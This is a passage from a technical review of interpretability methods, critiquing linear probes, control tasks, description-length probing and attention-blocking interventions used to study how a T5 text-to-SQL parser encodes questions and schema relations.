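On the real tags, the linear probe and the networks scored almost the same. On the random tags, the network with one hidden layer scored more than 20 points higher than the linear probe, so its score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. But the linear probe also got 71.2% of the random tags right, which shows that a linear probe can memorise a good deal if words recur often enough.

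Most of the probe networks' capacity was unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, tagging accuracy fell by only 0.1 points and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Stronger penalties on large weights also helped at the right setting, but dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, mostly did not.

The extra capacity also led the network to often mislabel singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them itself. A schema probe could similarly combine "this column is a foreign key" with "that column is a primary key" and predict that the first points to the second.

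### A control task for schema relations

Shao and Nakashole don't report a control task for link prediction. The obvious way to build one is to give every ordered pair of names a random relation, chosen from those possible for the two node types. For example, the pair "singer_id" and "name" might be labeled a foreign key, and would keep that label in every database where it occurred.

This control would make almost any probe look good. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task has a ceiling, because the probe can only know the random labels of items it saw in training. For the rest it has to guess. If a share ρ of the test items also occurs in training, and guessing succeeds with probability *c*, then

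$$\text{control ceiling} = \rho + (1-\rho)\,c$$

In ordinary English text, most of the words in a test set also occur in a large training set, so the ceiling is high. Spider's test databases do not appear in its training set, and few pairs of names recur. Suppose that 10% do. Guessing from the types of the two nodes is right 30.5% of the time, so the ceiling is 0.37 even for a probe with unlimited memory. The logistic regression scored 0.811 on the real relations and the two-layer network scored 0.860, so their selectivities would be at least 0.44 and 0.49. The larger probe could therefore come out as more selective for a reason unrelated to how much it can memorise.

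In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) encountered the same problem with another relation between pairs. They trained a small network on the vectors for countries' names to predict whether two countries share a border. For the control, they shuffled the labels and averaged the results of ten shuffles.

| Vectors | Border task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
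| BERT-large | 0.873 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| BERT | 0.856 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Word2Vec | 0.849 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.843 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa | 0.817 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 | 0.808 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

After shuffling, the label for France and Spain is unrelated to the label for any other pair. Nothing the probe memorises can help with new pairs, so with two possible labels its accuracy on them must be about one half. Selectivity is then the accuracy on the real labels minus one half, plus some noise. The noise is enough to rank Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, above BERT.

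One way to make the control harder for a schema probe is to attach the randomness to single names, since "name", "id" and "year" occur in many databases. Each distinct name gets a random colour, red or blue, and each pair is labelled with its combination of colours, which makes four labels. If 70% of the names in the test pairs also occur in training, the probe can have memorised both colours in about half of the pairs and one colour in most of the others. Its expected accuracy can then reach about 0.72, compared with 0.25 for guessing, and this gap is wide enough to measure memorisation.

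The other way is to divide the data by question. Each Spider database serves many questions, so the same databases, and nearly all the same pairs of schema items, could appear in both training and testing. The probe could then memorise actual foreign keys as well as random relations, which would raise both scores. Selectivity would measure how far the real score exceeded what memorisation alone can achieve.

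Even a well-built control task of this kind answers only part of the objection. When a probe is tested on new databases, memorising pairs helps it little, but learning a general rule, such as "two columns in different tables with the same name are a foreign key", can help it a lot. The probe could apply that rule using only the words, which the encoder preserves. Random labels follow no general rule, so a control task can't measure how well the probe learns one. The input-embedding baseline from the previous section would be a better check.

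### Should researchers use the best probe they can find?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think the whole worry rests on a false choice. In their view, there is no difference between a probe learning a task from the vectors and the vectors encoding the answer. They define what the vectors *R* contain about a label *T* as mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the label once the vectors are known:

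$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H* stands for entropy, the average uncertainty measured in bits. Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe *q* provides an upper limit. Its average loss on the labels, $H_q(T \mid R)$, equals the true uncertainty plus a penalty for every error in its probabilities, and this penalty is never negative. It follows that

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

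The right-hand side underestimates the true value when the probe is weak and gets closer to it as the probe improves. So researchers should choose the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

By the same theory, an encoder can't add information about the label that its input lacks. It also practically never loses any if every token in every possible sentence gets a slightly different vector, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption. Under that assumption, the vector for "country" in the music database identifies the entire input line, including the question and every other column. A T5 with random weights would meet the assumption just as well. Mutual information therefore can't explain why the probe scores 0.811 on one encoder and 0.284 on the other. The two encoders must differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, a notion that Pimentel and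 colleagues say needs a more formal definition.

I think this is a good reason not to describe a probe's score as the amount of information in the vectors, but it only weakly supports using the largest probe.

 If the question is how easily a probe can extract a relation, the limits of a linear probe are part of the test.

Pimentel and colleagues do want a baseline. They compare the vectors with a *control function*, a processed version $c(R)$ that keeps the word and discards its context, and call the difference the gain:

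$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

In estimates for eleven languages, BERT provided more information than the control for part-of-speech tagging in only five. For naming grammatical relations between words, it provided more in every language analysed, but at most 12% more. Most of what the probes predicted was available from the words alone.

A similar calculation shows that little of the link-prediction task concerns the relations themselves. Based on the published label counts, the 40 labels have an entropy of 5.1 bits per test pair. The types of the two nodes account for 3.1 of those bits, because knowing that a pair consists of a column and a table rules out most labels. That leaves 2.0 bits for everything else. We would need the probe's loss on both sets of vectors to calculate the gain over the input embeddings, but Shao and Nakashole report only accuracy and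 F1.

The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction between a representation encoding a task and a probe learning it, but they also show that selectivity and gain have the same error, apart from terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. The two criteria largely agreed in their experiments. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend using either kind of randomised control rather than relying on the probe's loss alone.

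### Measuring the effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from vectors. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label that it predicts with probability *p* takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to send. Without a probe, sending one of 40 labels takes 5.3 bits. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending it takes 0.15 bits.

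Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so its cost has to count as well. One method, the variational code, includes the cost of sending the probe's weights. The other, the online code, avoids sending them:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses that probe to send the next portion, up to 0.2% of the data.
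4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in larger and larger portions until Bob has all the labels.

With *K* possible labels and portions that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. If the vectors show the labels in a simple form, the probe learns quickly and the later portions are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, it predicts badly for a long time and the message grows.

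Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 contains ELMo's context-free word vectors. The lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
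| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one often depends on context. The real tags still have a much shorter description length. On layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The variational code gives similar results, and the lengths are stable across ten probe settings.

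For schema relations, it would be most useful to compare the code lengths for the input embeddings, the pretrained encoder and the tuned encoder. Each new portion of data should come from new databases, so that the probe can save bits only by learning something that generalizes across databases. Random labels for pairs would be no better as a control here than before. Because the pairs are new, their labels would take nearly as many bits to encode as they would without the probe, whatever the vectors contained.

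### When control tasks and random models disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that a control score, which is meant to measure the probe, also depends heavily on the vectors. They compared three ways of extracting parts of speech from GPT-2: logistic regression, a two-layer network, and a prompting method that trains a short prefix and has GPT-2 itself produce the tag. They tested each on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

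| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Selectivity | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the random-weight baseline, because with random weights it hardly beats always choosing the most common tag, which would be right 12.6% of the time. The control score fell for all three methods when the weights were random, although it should have been about the same on both models if it reflected only the probe's ability to memorise. Li and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption behind control tasks is wrong.

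An untrained network can also give a higher control score than a trained one. By Hewitt and Liang's figures, a linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 65.2% on its second. This differs from Li and colleagues' result probably because the untrained network still received ELMo's learned word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters. In both cases, the control score seems to be higher when the probe can identify each word more easily.

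The same probably applies to T5, where the decoder could recover twice as many names from the trained encoders as from the one with random weights. A control score for the link probe would therefore have to come from the same encoder as the real score, because a control score from the random-weight T5 would be too low.

### Controls built around position

More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two language models on 25 reasoning tasks. They took the vector at each token of a model's written reasoning and inserted it into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. If the answer was correct, they labelled the vector "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from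 the vector.

Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a vector came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to measure this:

- The *origin control* gives every position in the reasoning one fixed random label. A probe can solve it only by recognising positions.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which question succeeds becomes random.

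They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one, so that 0.5 is chance. These are averages over the 25 tasks:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes clearly use more than position. They beat the within-position control on every task for both models, although the margin was only 0.04 on Causal Judgement with Qwen.

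Mehrafarin and Konstas also avoided the border study's mistake. When they tested a probe on a task it hadn't been trained on, they dropped the origin control, because position labels in one task are arbitrary and unrelated to those in another, so the control would have scored at chance automatically. They kept the within-position control because success rates by position could carry over between tasks. Those rates hardly carried over, and the control scored 0.518 and 0.507.

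The within-position control would suit schema relations well. For foreign keys, one could group the column pairs by surface cues: whether the names match, whether each name ends in "id", and how far apart the columns are in the input line. Shuffling the real labels within each group would keep the group's share of foreign keys but otherwise randomize the labels. The same groups occur in new databases, so the control score wouldn't be low by construction. If the real probe scored higher than the control, the difference would have to come from something other than the listed cues, though possibly from a cue that nobody thought to list.

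Such a control can also show that a probe doesn't depend on a simple cue. Columns of the same table are adjacent in the input line, so distance is a strong cue for "same table". In a schema with 28 columns in five tables of five or six columns each, a rule that labels two columns "same table" whenever they are at most four places apart would find 95% of the true pairs and wrongly include 13% of the others. With equal numbers of same-table and different-table pairs, its F1 would be about 0.92. Real tables vary more in size, which would lower the figure, but the T5 probe's F1 is only 0.627. The probe evidently makes little use of distance, so this cue isn't inflating its score.

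In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting control-task baselines and using the simplest probe that works. They also write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. For relations between pairs, this is true only if the probe could have solved the control task.

### How much could the two T5 probes have learned?

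The logistic regression has 122,920 parameters and the two-layer network 199,272. How much of the task they could memorise depends on the number of training pairs, which Shao and Nakashole don't give. The test set seems to have about 30 pairs per question, so if they used all 7,000 training questions at the same rate, there were roughly 207,000 training pairs. A linear classifier can fit random yes-or-no labels for only about two examples per weight. With 3,073 parameters for each relation, the logistic regression could memorise around 6,000 arbitrary cases, a small fraction of the total. Most of what it memorised would also be useless on the test set, because the test databases are new.

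The probe's penalty on large weights does little to restrain it. At C = 1.0, the penalty becomes weaker as the training set grows, and with 207,000 pairs it is only about 0.000005 per example. The weakest penalty that Mehrafarin and Konstas tried was 0.0001, about twenty times stronger, but the comparison is rough because they rescaled their vectors first. Repeating the link-prediction test with several values of C would take little compute.

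Memorisation is therefore a minor concern for the logistic regression. The larger concern is that it may have learned a rule for the relation, and how serious this is varies by relation. For name matches and foreign keys between columns, the shortcuts described in the previous section would let the probe itself perform the decisive step in identifying the relation. The concern does not arise for "same table", because the probe did not score highly on it.

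The objection that the probe learned the relation itself applies more strongly to the two-layer network than to the logistic regression. The network's advantage is 4.9 points on the tuned encoder but only 2.6 on the random one, so how much the extra capacity helps depends on what the vectors contain. The tuned vectors could encode the relation in a non-linear form, or they could just preserve the words well enough for the network to infer the relation. Shao and Nakashole give no per-relation F1 scores for the network, so we can't see which relations it improves on.

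The probe has 64 hidden units, between the 10 and the 1,000 that Hewitt and Liang tried for tagging. Retraining it at several sizes would help to separate the two explanations. If ten units were enough to reach 0.86, the probe would probably be using evidence that the encoder already provides in a fairly simple form. If accuracy kept rising as the probe grew, it would more likely be learning the relations itself.

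## Does the text-to-SQL model use these relations?

A probe can find information in the encoder's vectors that the decoder never uses. Shao and Nakashole acknowledge that their probes cannot rule this out, so they ran a second set of experiments on the same parser. In these *interventions*, they damaged or blocked part of the model as it ran and measured how its output changed. The results are good evidence that the parser uses the question when it encodes columns, but we can learn much less from them about relations between schema items.

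### Measuring the damage

Most of the tests measure the prediction of one name at a time. Shao and Nakashole give the decoder the correct SQL up to some point, such as "SELECT song_name FROM singer WHERE", and record the probability it assigns to the correct next item, here the column "age". If a name has several tokens, they use the lowest token probability. They average over the cases that the intact parser gets right (1,436 out of 2,002 for columns). The intact parser assigns these columns an average probability of 0.991.

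When they study a column's vector, they leave out columns whose names appear more than once in the schema, because it's unclear which copy should count as the target. In the music database, this would exclude "name" and "singer_id" in both tables, including the only foreign key. So the tests omit many of the columns for which a relation would matter most.

### Which vectors the decoder needs

In the simplest intervention, Shao and Nakashole replace vectors with zeros, either at the input, so the encoder never receives the information, or after the last encoder layer, so only the decoder loses it. The table shows the model's confidence in the correct column.

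| What they zeroed | At the input | After the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.248 | 0.912 |
| The correct column | 0.392 | 0.524 |
| All other schema items | 0.900 | 0.985 |
| The whole schema | 0.408 | 0.482 |

Removing the question at the input does severe damage, while removing its vectors after the encoder does little. The encoder must therefore have copied most of what the decoder needs to name a column from the question's vectors into others. It most likely copied this information into the column's own vector, since zeroing that vector does almost as much damage as zeroing the whole schema.

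Even without that vector, confidence was 0.524, partly because the decoder can copy a name from the question. In a related test, Shao and Nakashole stopped the decoder from attending to the correct column. Confidence was 0.517 when the column's exact name appeared in the question and 0.200 when no part of it did.

They also reversed the procedure. They zeroed the question at the input, ran the encoder, and then replaced some of the damaged final vectors with those from a normal run:

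| Vectors restored | Confidence in the correct column |
|---|---|
| None | 0.049 |
| All other schema items | 0.152 |
| The question | 0.615 |
| The correct column | 0.729 |
| The whole schema | 0.850 |
| Everything | 0.991 |

(The main text prints lower figures, such as 0.566 for the question and 0.680 for the correct column. These seem to be gains over the starting value of 0.049. Adding 0.049 makes three of them match, to four decimal places, the confidence that the appendix gives for the same condition. The starting value itself is odd, because the first table gives 0.248 for what looks like the same damage.)

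Restoring a single column's vector raises confidence from 0.049 to 0.729, so that vector must contain information from the question that helps the decoder choose the column. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier can use the encoder's attention weights to predict which columns a query needs.

The 0.615 for the question is the parser's confidence for column names when it encodes the schema without seeing the question. The decoder still has normal question vectors, but the column vectors contain nothing about what the user asked. For table names, confidence falls further, to 0.447. Encoding the question without the schema has little effect, with confidence at 0.961 for columns and 0.980 for tables. When the encoder combines the two, the useful information therefore passes mainly from the question into the schema vectors.

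### Do schema vectors describe only their own item?

Shao and Nakashole call the schema vectors "ego-centric", meaning that each one mainly contains information about its own table or column. Their main evidence is that zeroing the final vectors of all other schema items leaves confidence at 0.985. The decoder evidently needs very little from the other items' vectors to name a column.

But this test also makes the task easier, because zeroing every other schema item leaves the correct column as the only one whose name the decoder can read from the schema. If the model normally uses relations to choose between competing columns, it no longer has to do so in this test.

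Their own counts show this effect. When they corrupted the other schema items, the parser got 103 columns wrong that it had got right before, but also 66 right that it had got wrong before. The confidence scores cover only cases that the intact parser gets right, so they leave out the 66.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests that keep a few components of a model and replace everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the other components were set to zero and in 3% when they were given values from another input. Zeroing preserved the prediction more often because it also removed components that made the prediction less likely. For the T5 parser, a harder test would give the other columns the vectors they have when the parser encodes the same schema with a different question, so that the decoder would still have several readable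 names to choose from.

The 0.985 is also compatible with a column's vector containing information about other items. Zeroing the others at the input lowers confidence to 0.900, so the encoder does use them. If the vector for concert.singer_id records that the column is a foreign key, that information remains when the other vectors are removed, so the probe could still detect the relation and the decoder could still use it.

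### Blocking attention

The encoder can move information between tokens only through attention, so Shao and Nakashole also blocked attention between parts of the input, using two methods. The first sets the chosen attention weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second sets the corresponding scores to minus infinity before the model converts them into weights, so the remaining weights increase and still add up to 1.

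| Blocked in all layers | Weights set to zero | Scores set to minus infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder: schema items attending to the question | 0.907 | 0.688 |
| Encoder: question words attending to the schema | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Decoder: attending to the question | 0.906 | 0.913 |
| Schema to question in the encoder, and decoder to question | 0.641 | 0.299 |

With the second method, blocking the encoder's route from the question to the schema lowers performance by 30 points and blocking the decoder's route lowers it by 8, but blocking both lowers it by 69. Shao and Nakashole call this "duplicative robustness". They conclude that the encoder and the decoder have both learned to combine the question with the schema, and that removing one copy of this ability might be a way to compress the model.

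The result shows that the decoder can get information about the question by two routes. It is weaker evidence that two parts of the model have the same ability, because with both routes blocked, almost nothing from the question can reach the choice of column, and any model would do badly. To show that the abilities are the same, one would have to compare which columns each part can find alone.

The available comparison suggests a difference. Shao and Nakashole split the columns by whether their names appear in the question, and blocked attention by setting weights to zero:

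| Column name in the question | Columns | Encoder route blocked | Decoder route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 791 | 0.946 | 0.901 |
| Partial match | 443 | 0.861 | 0.886 |
| No match | 202 | 0.846 | 0.925 |

Blocking the encoder does the most harm when the column's name is missing from the question. For these columns, confidence stays at 0.925 when the decoder can't attend to the question. The encoder therefore seems to link question words to columns with different names, which the probe's scores could not establish. Some of these columns may be easy to guess from the schema and the SQL generated so far, so such links may not fully explain the 0.925.

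### Why the two methods disagree

Both methods remove exactly the same connections, yet they give 0.907 and 0.688 for the encoder. In a single attention head, the difference is just a matter of scale. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, $v_j$ the information it receives from *j*, *B* the set of blocked tokens, and $m_i$ the total weight that token *i* gave to the blocked tokens. The head's output for token *i* becomes

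$$o_i^{\text{weights}} = \sum_{j \notin B} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i^{\text{scores}} = \frac{1}{1-m_i} \sum_{j \notin B} a_{ij} v_j$$

The first method makes the output too small, and the second magnifies what remains. In the last-layer head where relevant columns put 73% of their attention on the question and irrelevant columns put 6%, blocking the question with the second method would multiply the remaining information by about 3.7 for relevant columns and 1.06 for irrelevant ones. The intervention therefore distorts the vectors of the relevant columns most. Shao and Nakashole offer a similar explanation: strong attention to one section also keeps out information from other sections.

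Keeping the question out of the column vectors lowers the score by 8 points (weights set to zero) to 38 points (schema encoded with a zeroed question), depending on the method. Every method shows a drop, but its size is uncertain, and neither figure measures only lost information.

The joint results raise the same doubt. Blocking both routes by setting weights to zero leaves confidence at 0.641, but zeroing the question at the input leaves it at 0.248 or less. Either information about the question gets past the block, perhaps through separators and other tokens that belong to neither section, or zeroing the question lowers confidence by more than the loss of its content would. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also found that blocking attention inside the encoder gave noisier results than blocking the decoder's attention to the encoder.

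### Effects on complete queries

Shao and Nakashole repeated the attention tests with the parser writing whole queries on its own, and measured its execution accuracy. All but one of the rows with a block use the minus-infinity method.

| Blocked attention | Layers | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.681 |
| Encoder, schema to question | Lower half | 0.665 |
| Encoder, schema to question | Upper half | 0.436 |
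| Encoder, schema to question | All | 0.237 |
| The same, with weights set to zero | All | 0.539 |
| Decoder to question | All | 0.081 |
| Decoder to schema | All | 0.064 |

The encoder seems to combine the question with the schema mostly in its upper half. Blocking all layers removes about two thirds of the correct queries, roughly as expected from the single-name results. If errors were independent, a query with two columns and one table would stay correct with a probability of about $0.69^3$, or a third.

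Blocking the decoder's access to the question does far more harm here than in the column test, where confidence remained at 0.913. In a sample of 50 queries, most errors were missing or wrong functions, such as COUNT, or conditions. When Shao and Nakashole blocked the schema instead, 46 of 50 queries contained invented table or column names. So the decoder relies on the question for the form of the query and on the schema vectors for the names. The redundancy applies to choosing columns, not to the form of the query.

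They also blocked the decoder's attention to the SQL it had already written. In the lower layers, this mostly caused unmatched brackets or quotation marks and misspelled keywords. In the upper layers, it often produced English in place of SQL, such as "arranged alphabetically" for ORDER BY. These errors are evidence about how the decoder builds a query, but they don't bear on schema relations.

### Can we trust the zeros?

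In an ordinary run, no token has a final vector of all zeros, so the decoder has never learned how to handle one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that there's no reason to expect it to be neutral. Shao and Nakashole chose zeros because adding random noise, which earlier researchers had used on GPT-2, rarely changed T5's predictions. That is a practical reason, but it means they rejected a milder intervention whose results suggested the parser was robust.

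Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing a value can hurt a model. The replacement deletes information, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them false or incoherent information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 on a task about names, this caused only 11.1% of the damage that zeroing the output did, so most of the harm from zeroing came from something other than the lost information.

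Nobody has measured this ratio for T5's final vectors, and it could be quite different. The doubt is mainly about the large drops, such as the fall to 0.524 when the correct column's vector is missing. Spoofing can't explain why zeroing the other schema items has so little effect, but removing competing names can.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) suggests that replacing a value with one from another input is probably the most principled choice, because the model actually produces such values. *TinySQL* (2025) applies this idea to the input of a small text-to-SQL model by changing names in either the instruction or the schema. The model took table names from the schema and column names from the instruction, a shortcut that worked because the instruction and schema used matching names in its simple dataset. Similar swaps would be easy to try on the T5 parser.

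The restoration tests are more reliable, since each restored vector comes from a normal run. But they still create an unnatural combination of a normal column vector and damaged question vectors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and these may even produce the expected answer.

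Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for signs of this in four unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test that deliberately excluded the directions most likely to contain the real signal. Their check can miss unusual *combinations* of normal values, and the T5 restorations might have this problem. Still, the jump from 0.049 to 0.729 is hard to attribute to an accident, because the restorations bring back the particular column that the question calls for.

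### When a second pathway hides the first

The parser has two routes from the question, so blocking only one understates how much the model normally uses it. Blocking only the decoder route leaves the score at 0.913, which makes that route look unimportant, but blocking it when the encoder route is already blocked lowers the score by 39 points.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-studied parallel in GPT-2, where three attention heads help the model complete a sentence with the right name. Removing them reduces the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In T5, blocking both routes by the minus-infinity method causes a loss 1.8 times the sum of the losses from blocking each route alone.

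Researchers disagree about whether a model like this adapts to damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes "self-repair", in which later components compensate for a missing one, as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair is an opposing effect that was already present before the intervention. In four language models, 68 of the 81 internal directions they examined responded in proportion to the strength of the intervention, as this explanation predicts.

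For T5, one could check whether the decoder attends more to the question when the encoder route is blocked. If it doesn't, both routes were probably already active. Either way, a small effect from blocking one route is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that route. The same applies to schema relations, because the decoder might compare two columns itself if it couldn't get their relation from the encoder.

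### Relations between schema items

The closest thing to a test of schema-internal relations is in the appendix. Shao and Nakashole prevented the table or column that the decoder had to output next from attending to different parts of the input throughout the encoder.

| The item could not attend to | Confidence, columns | Confidence, tables |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.859 | 0.955 |
| Other schema items | 0.920 | 0.796 |
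| The question and other schema items | 0.674 | 0.569 |
| The learned prefix entries | 0.850 | 0.590 |

Tables depend on other schema items much more than columns do. This may be because the model uses membership. If someone asks for singers from France, "France" suggests the column "country", which belongs to the singer table. The table's vector could then pick up information about the question through its columns.

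But the block removes *all* other schema items, including columns of unrelated tables. Blocking the prefix entries (last row) harms table names even more, although those entries are the same for every input and contain nothing about this question or schema. A drop of this size therefore needn't come from losing a relation.

A better experiment would compare the effect of blocking a table's own columns with that of blocking the same number of columns from other tables. Recent work on other models includes such controls. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from an identity to the cultural item associated with it and, as a control, from an unrelated identity to the same item. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks several kinds of connection in the same layers, and gives as its reason that blocking changes the model's computation, not just its input.

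Shao and Nakashole don't report separate results for the columns in a join condition, the obvious place to look for foreign keys. Among the SQL keywords and operators they do list, JOIN is affected most when schema items can't attend to one another, with confidence falling to 0.189. However, this result seems to cover only the 44 cases, out of 496, in which blocking attention made the prediction wrong. The block also prevents each item from attending to its own tokens. And to write JOIN, the model only has to identify the need for another table, not the columns that connect the two tables.

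A similar parser's errors suggest that finding the right key is often difficult. *DocuT5* classified 214 wrong queries from a three-billion-parameter T5 and attributed 19.6% of them to incorrect foreign keys. In one, the parser joined city.id to country.code when it should have used city.countrycode. Most of the foreign-key errors occurred in databases with inconsistent column names, as one would expect if the model relied heavily on matching names to find joins.

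Adding the foreign keys to the input raised T5-large's execution accuracy from 72.9% to 77.0% when a checker rejected invalid SQL during generation. Without the checker, accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 67.5%. The first result suggests that the parser hadn't been making full use of the keys, either because the encoder hadn't inferred them or because the decoder didn't use what the encoder inferred.

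The same tools could test a foreign key more directly. In the music database, one could block attention between concert.singer_id and singer.singer_id in the encoder and record the decoder's confidence in the join condition, then block the same number of unrelated column pairs as a control. The decoder would have to generate the whole join condition, because if it were given "singer.singer_id =", it could copy the shared column name. If the block had no effect, the encoder might still have marked each column as a key separately, or the decoder might have matched the two names itself.

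## Can a model encode something it does not use?

The interventions on the T5 parser damaged whole vectors or blocked whole attention routes, so they couldn't isolate the information the probe had decoded. The decoder might not use the signal that lets a probe find foreign keys. Two papers from 2020 showed that probes can find information a model doesn't need, and researchers have since developed edits that target only the decoded information.

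### Properties the training task didn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They then probed the sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

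They trained models on examples in which a property never varied, so it couldn't help the model choose between answers. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs (out of 392,702) with both main verbs in the past. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on equally many pairs from the full dataset, where tense varied. The table gives the probe's accuracy for two of their encoders. Guessing would score 50%.

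| Property | Encoder | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Tense | Recurrent network | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Subject number | Sum of word vectors | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Subject number | Recurrent network | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Object number | Sum of word vectors | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Object number | Recurrent network | 72.7% | 72.8% |

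Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for the simpler encoder trained on the full dataset. Similarly, most of what the link probe decodes from T5 was available before the model learned to write SQL.

A model can encode information it doesn't use even without pretraining. In a synthetic test by Ravichander and colleagues, a model had to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* started with the same letter. They inserted a *c*, which was irrelevant to the task, into half of the strings at random. A probe could still tell from a string's vector whether it contained a *c*, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller vectors retained less of this information, although the model did its main task equally well. A model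 with spare capacity can evidently keep information it doesn't need, and T5-large may have such capacity because it represents each token with 1,024 numbers.

The probe's accuracy is nearly the same whether or not tense could have helped the model, so we can't infer from it whether a model trained on ordinary data uses tense or ignores it.

### Removing a decoded property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from the model's vectors and measuring whether its predictions got worse.

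Suppose a linear probe detects a property from the weighted sum $w \cdot h$, where *h* is the model's vector. Subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w* makes this sum zero for every input:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

A probe with several labels has a matrix of weights *W*, with one row for each label. The corresponding edit multiplies *h* by a projection matrix:

$$h' = P h, \qquad P = I - W^{+} W$$

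Here *I* is the identity matrix and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. Since $W h' = 0$, the probe has the same output for every input.

But a new probe trained on the edited vectors may still recover the property from the directions that remain because, as *Null It Out* (2020) explains, several directions often carry part of the same information. The paper's solution, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), is to remove the new probe's directions as well, then repeat with another probe. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a probe could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

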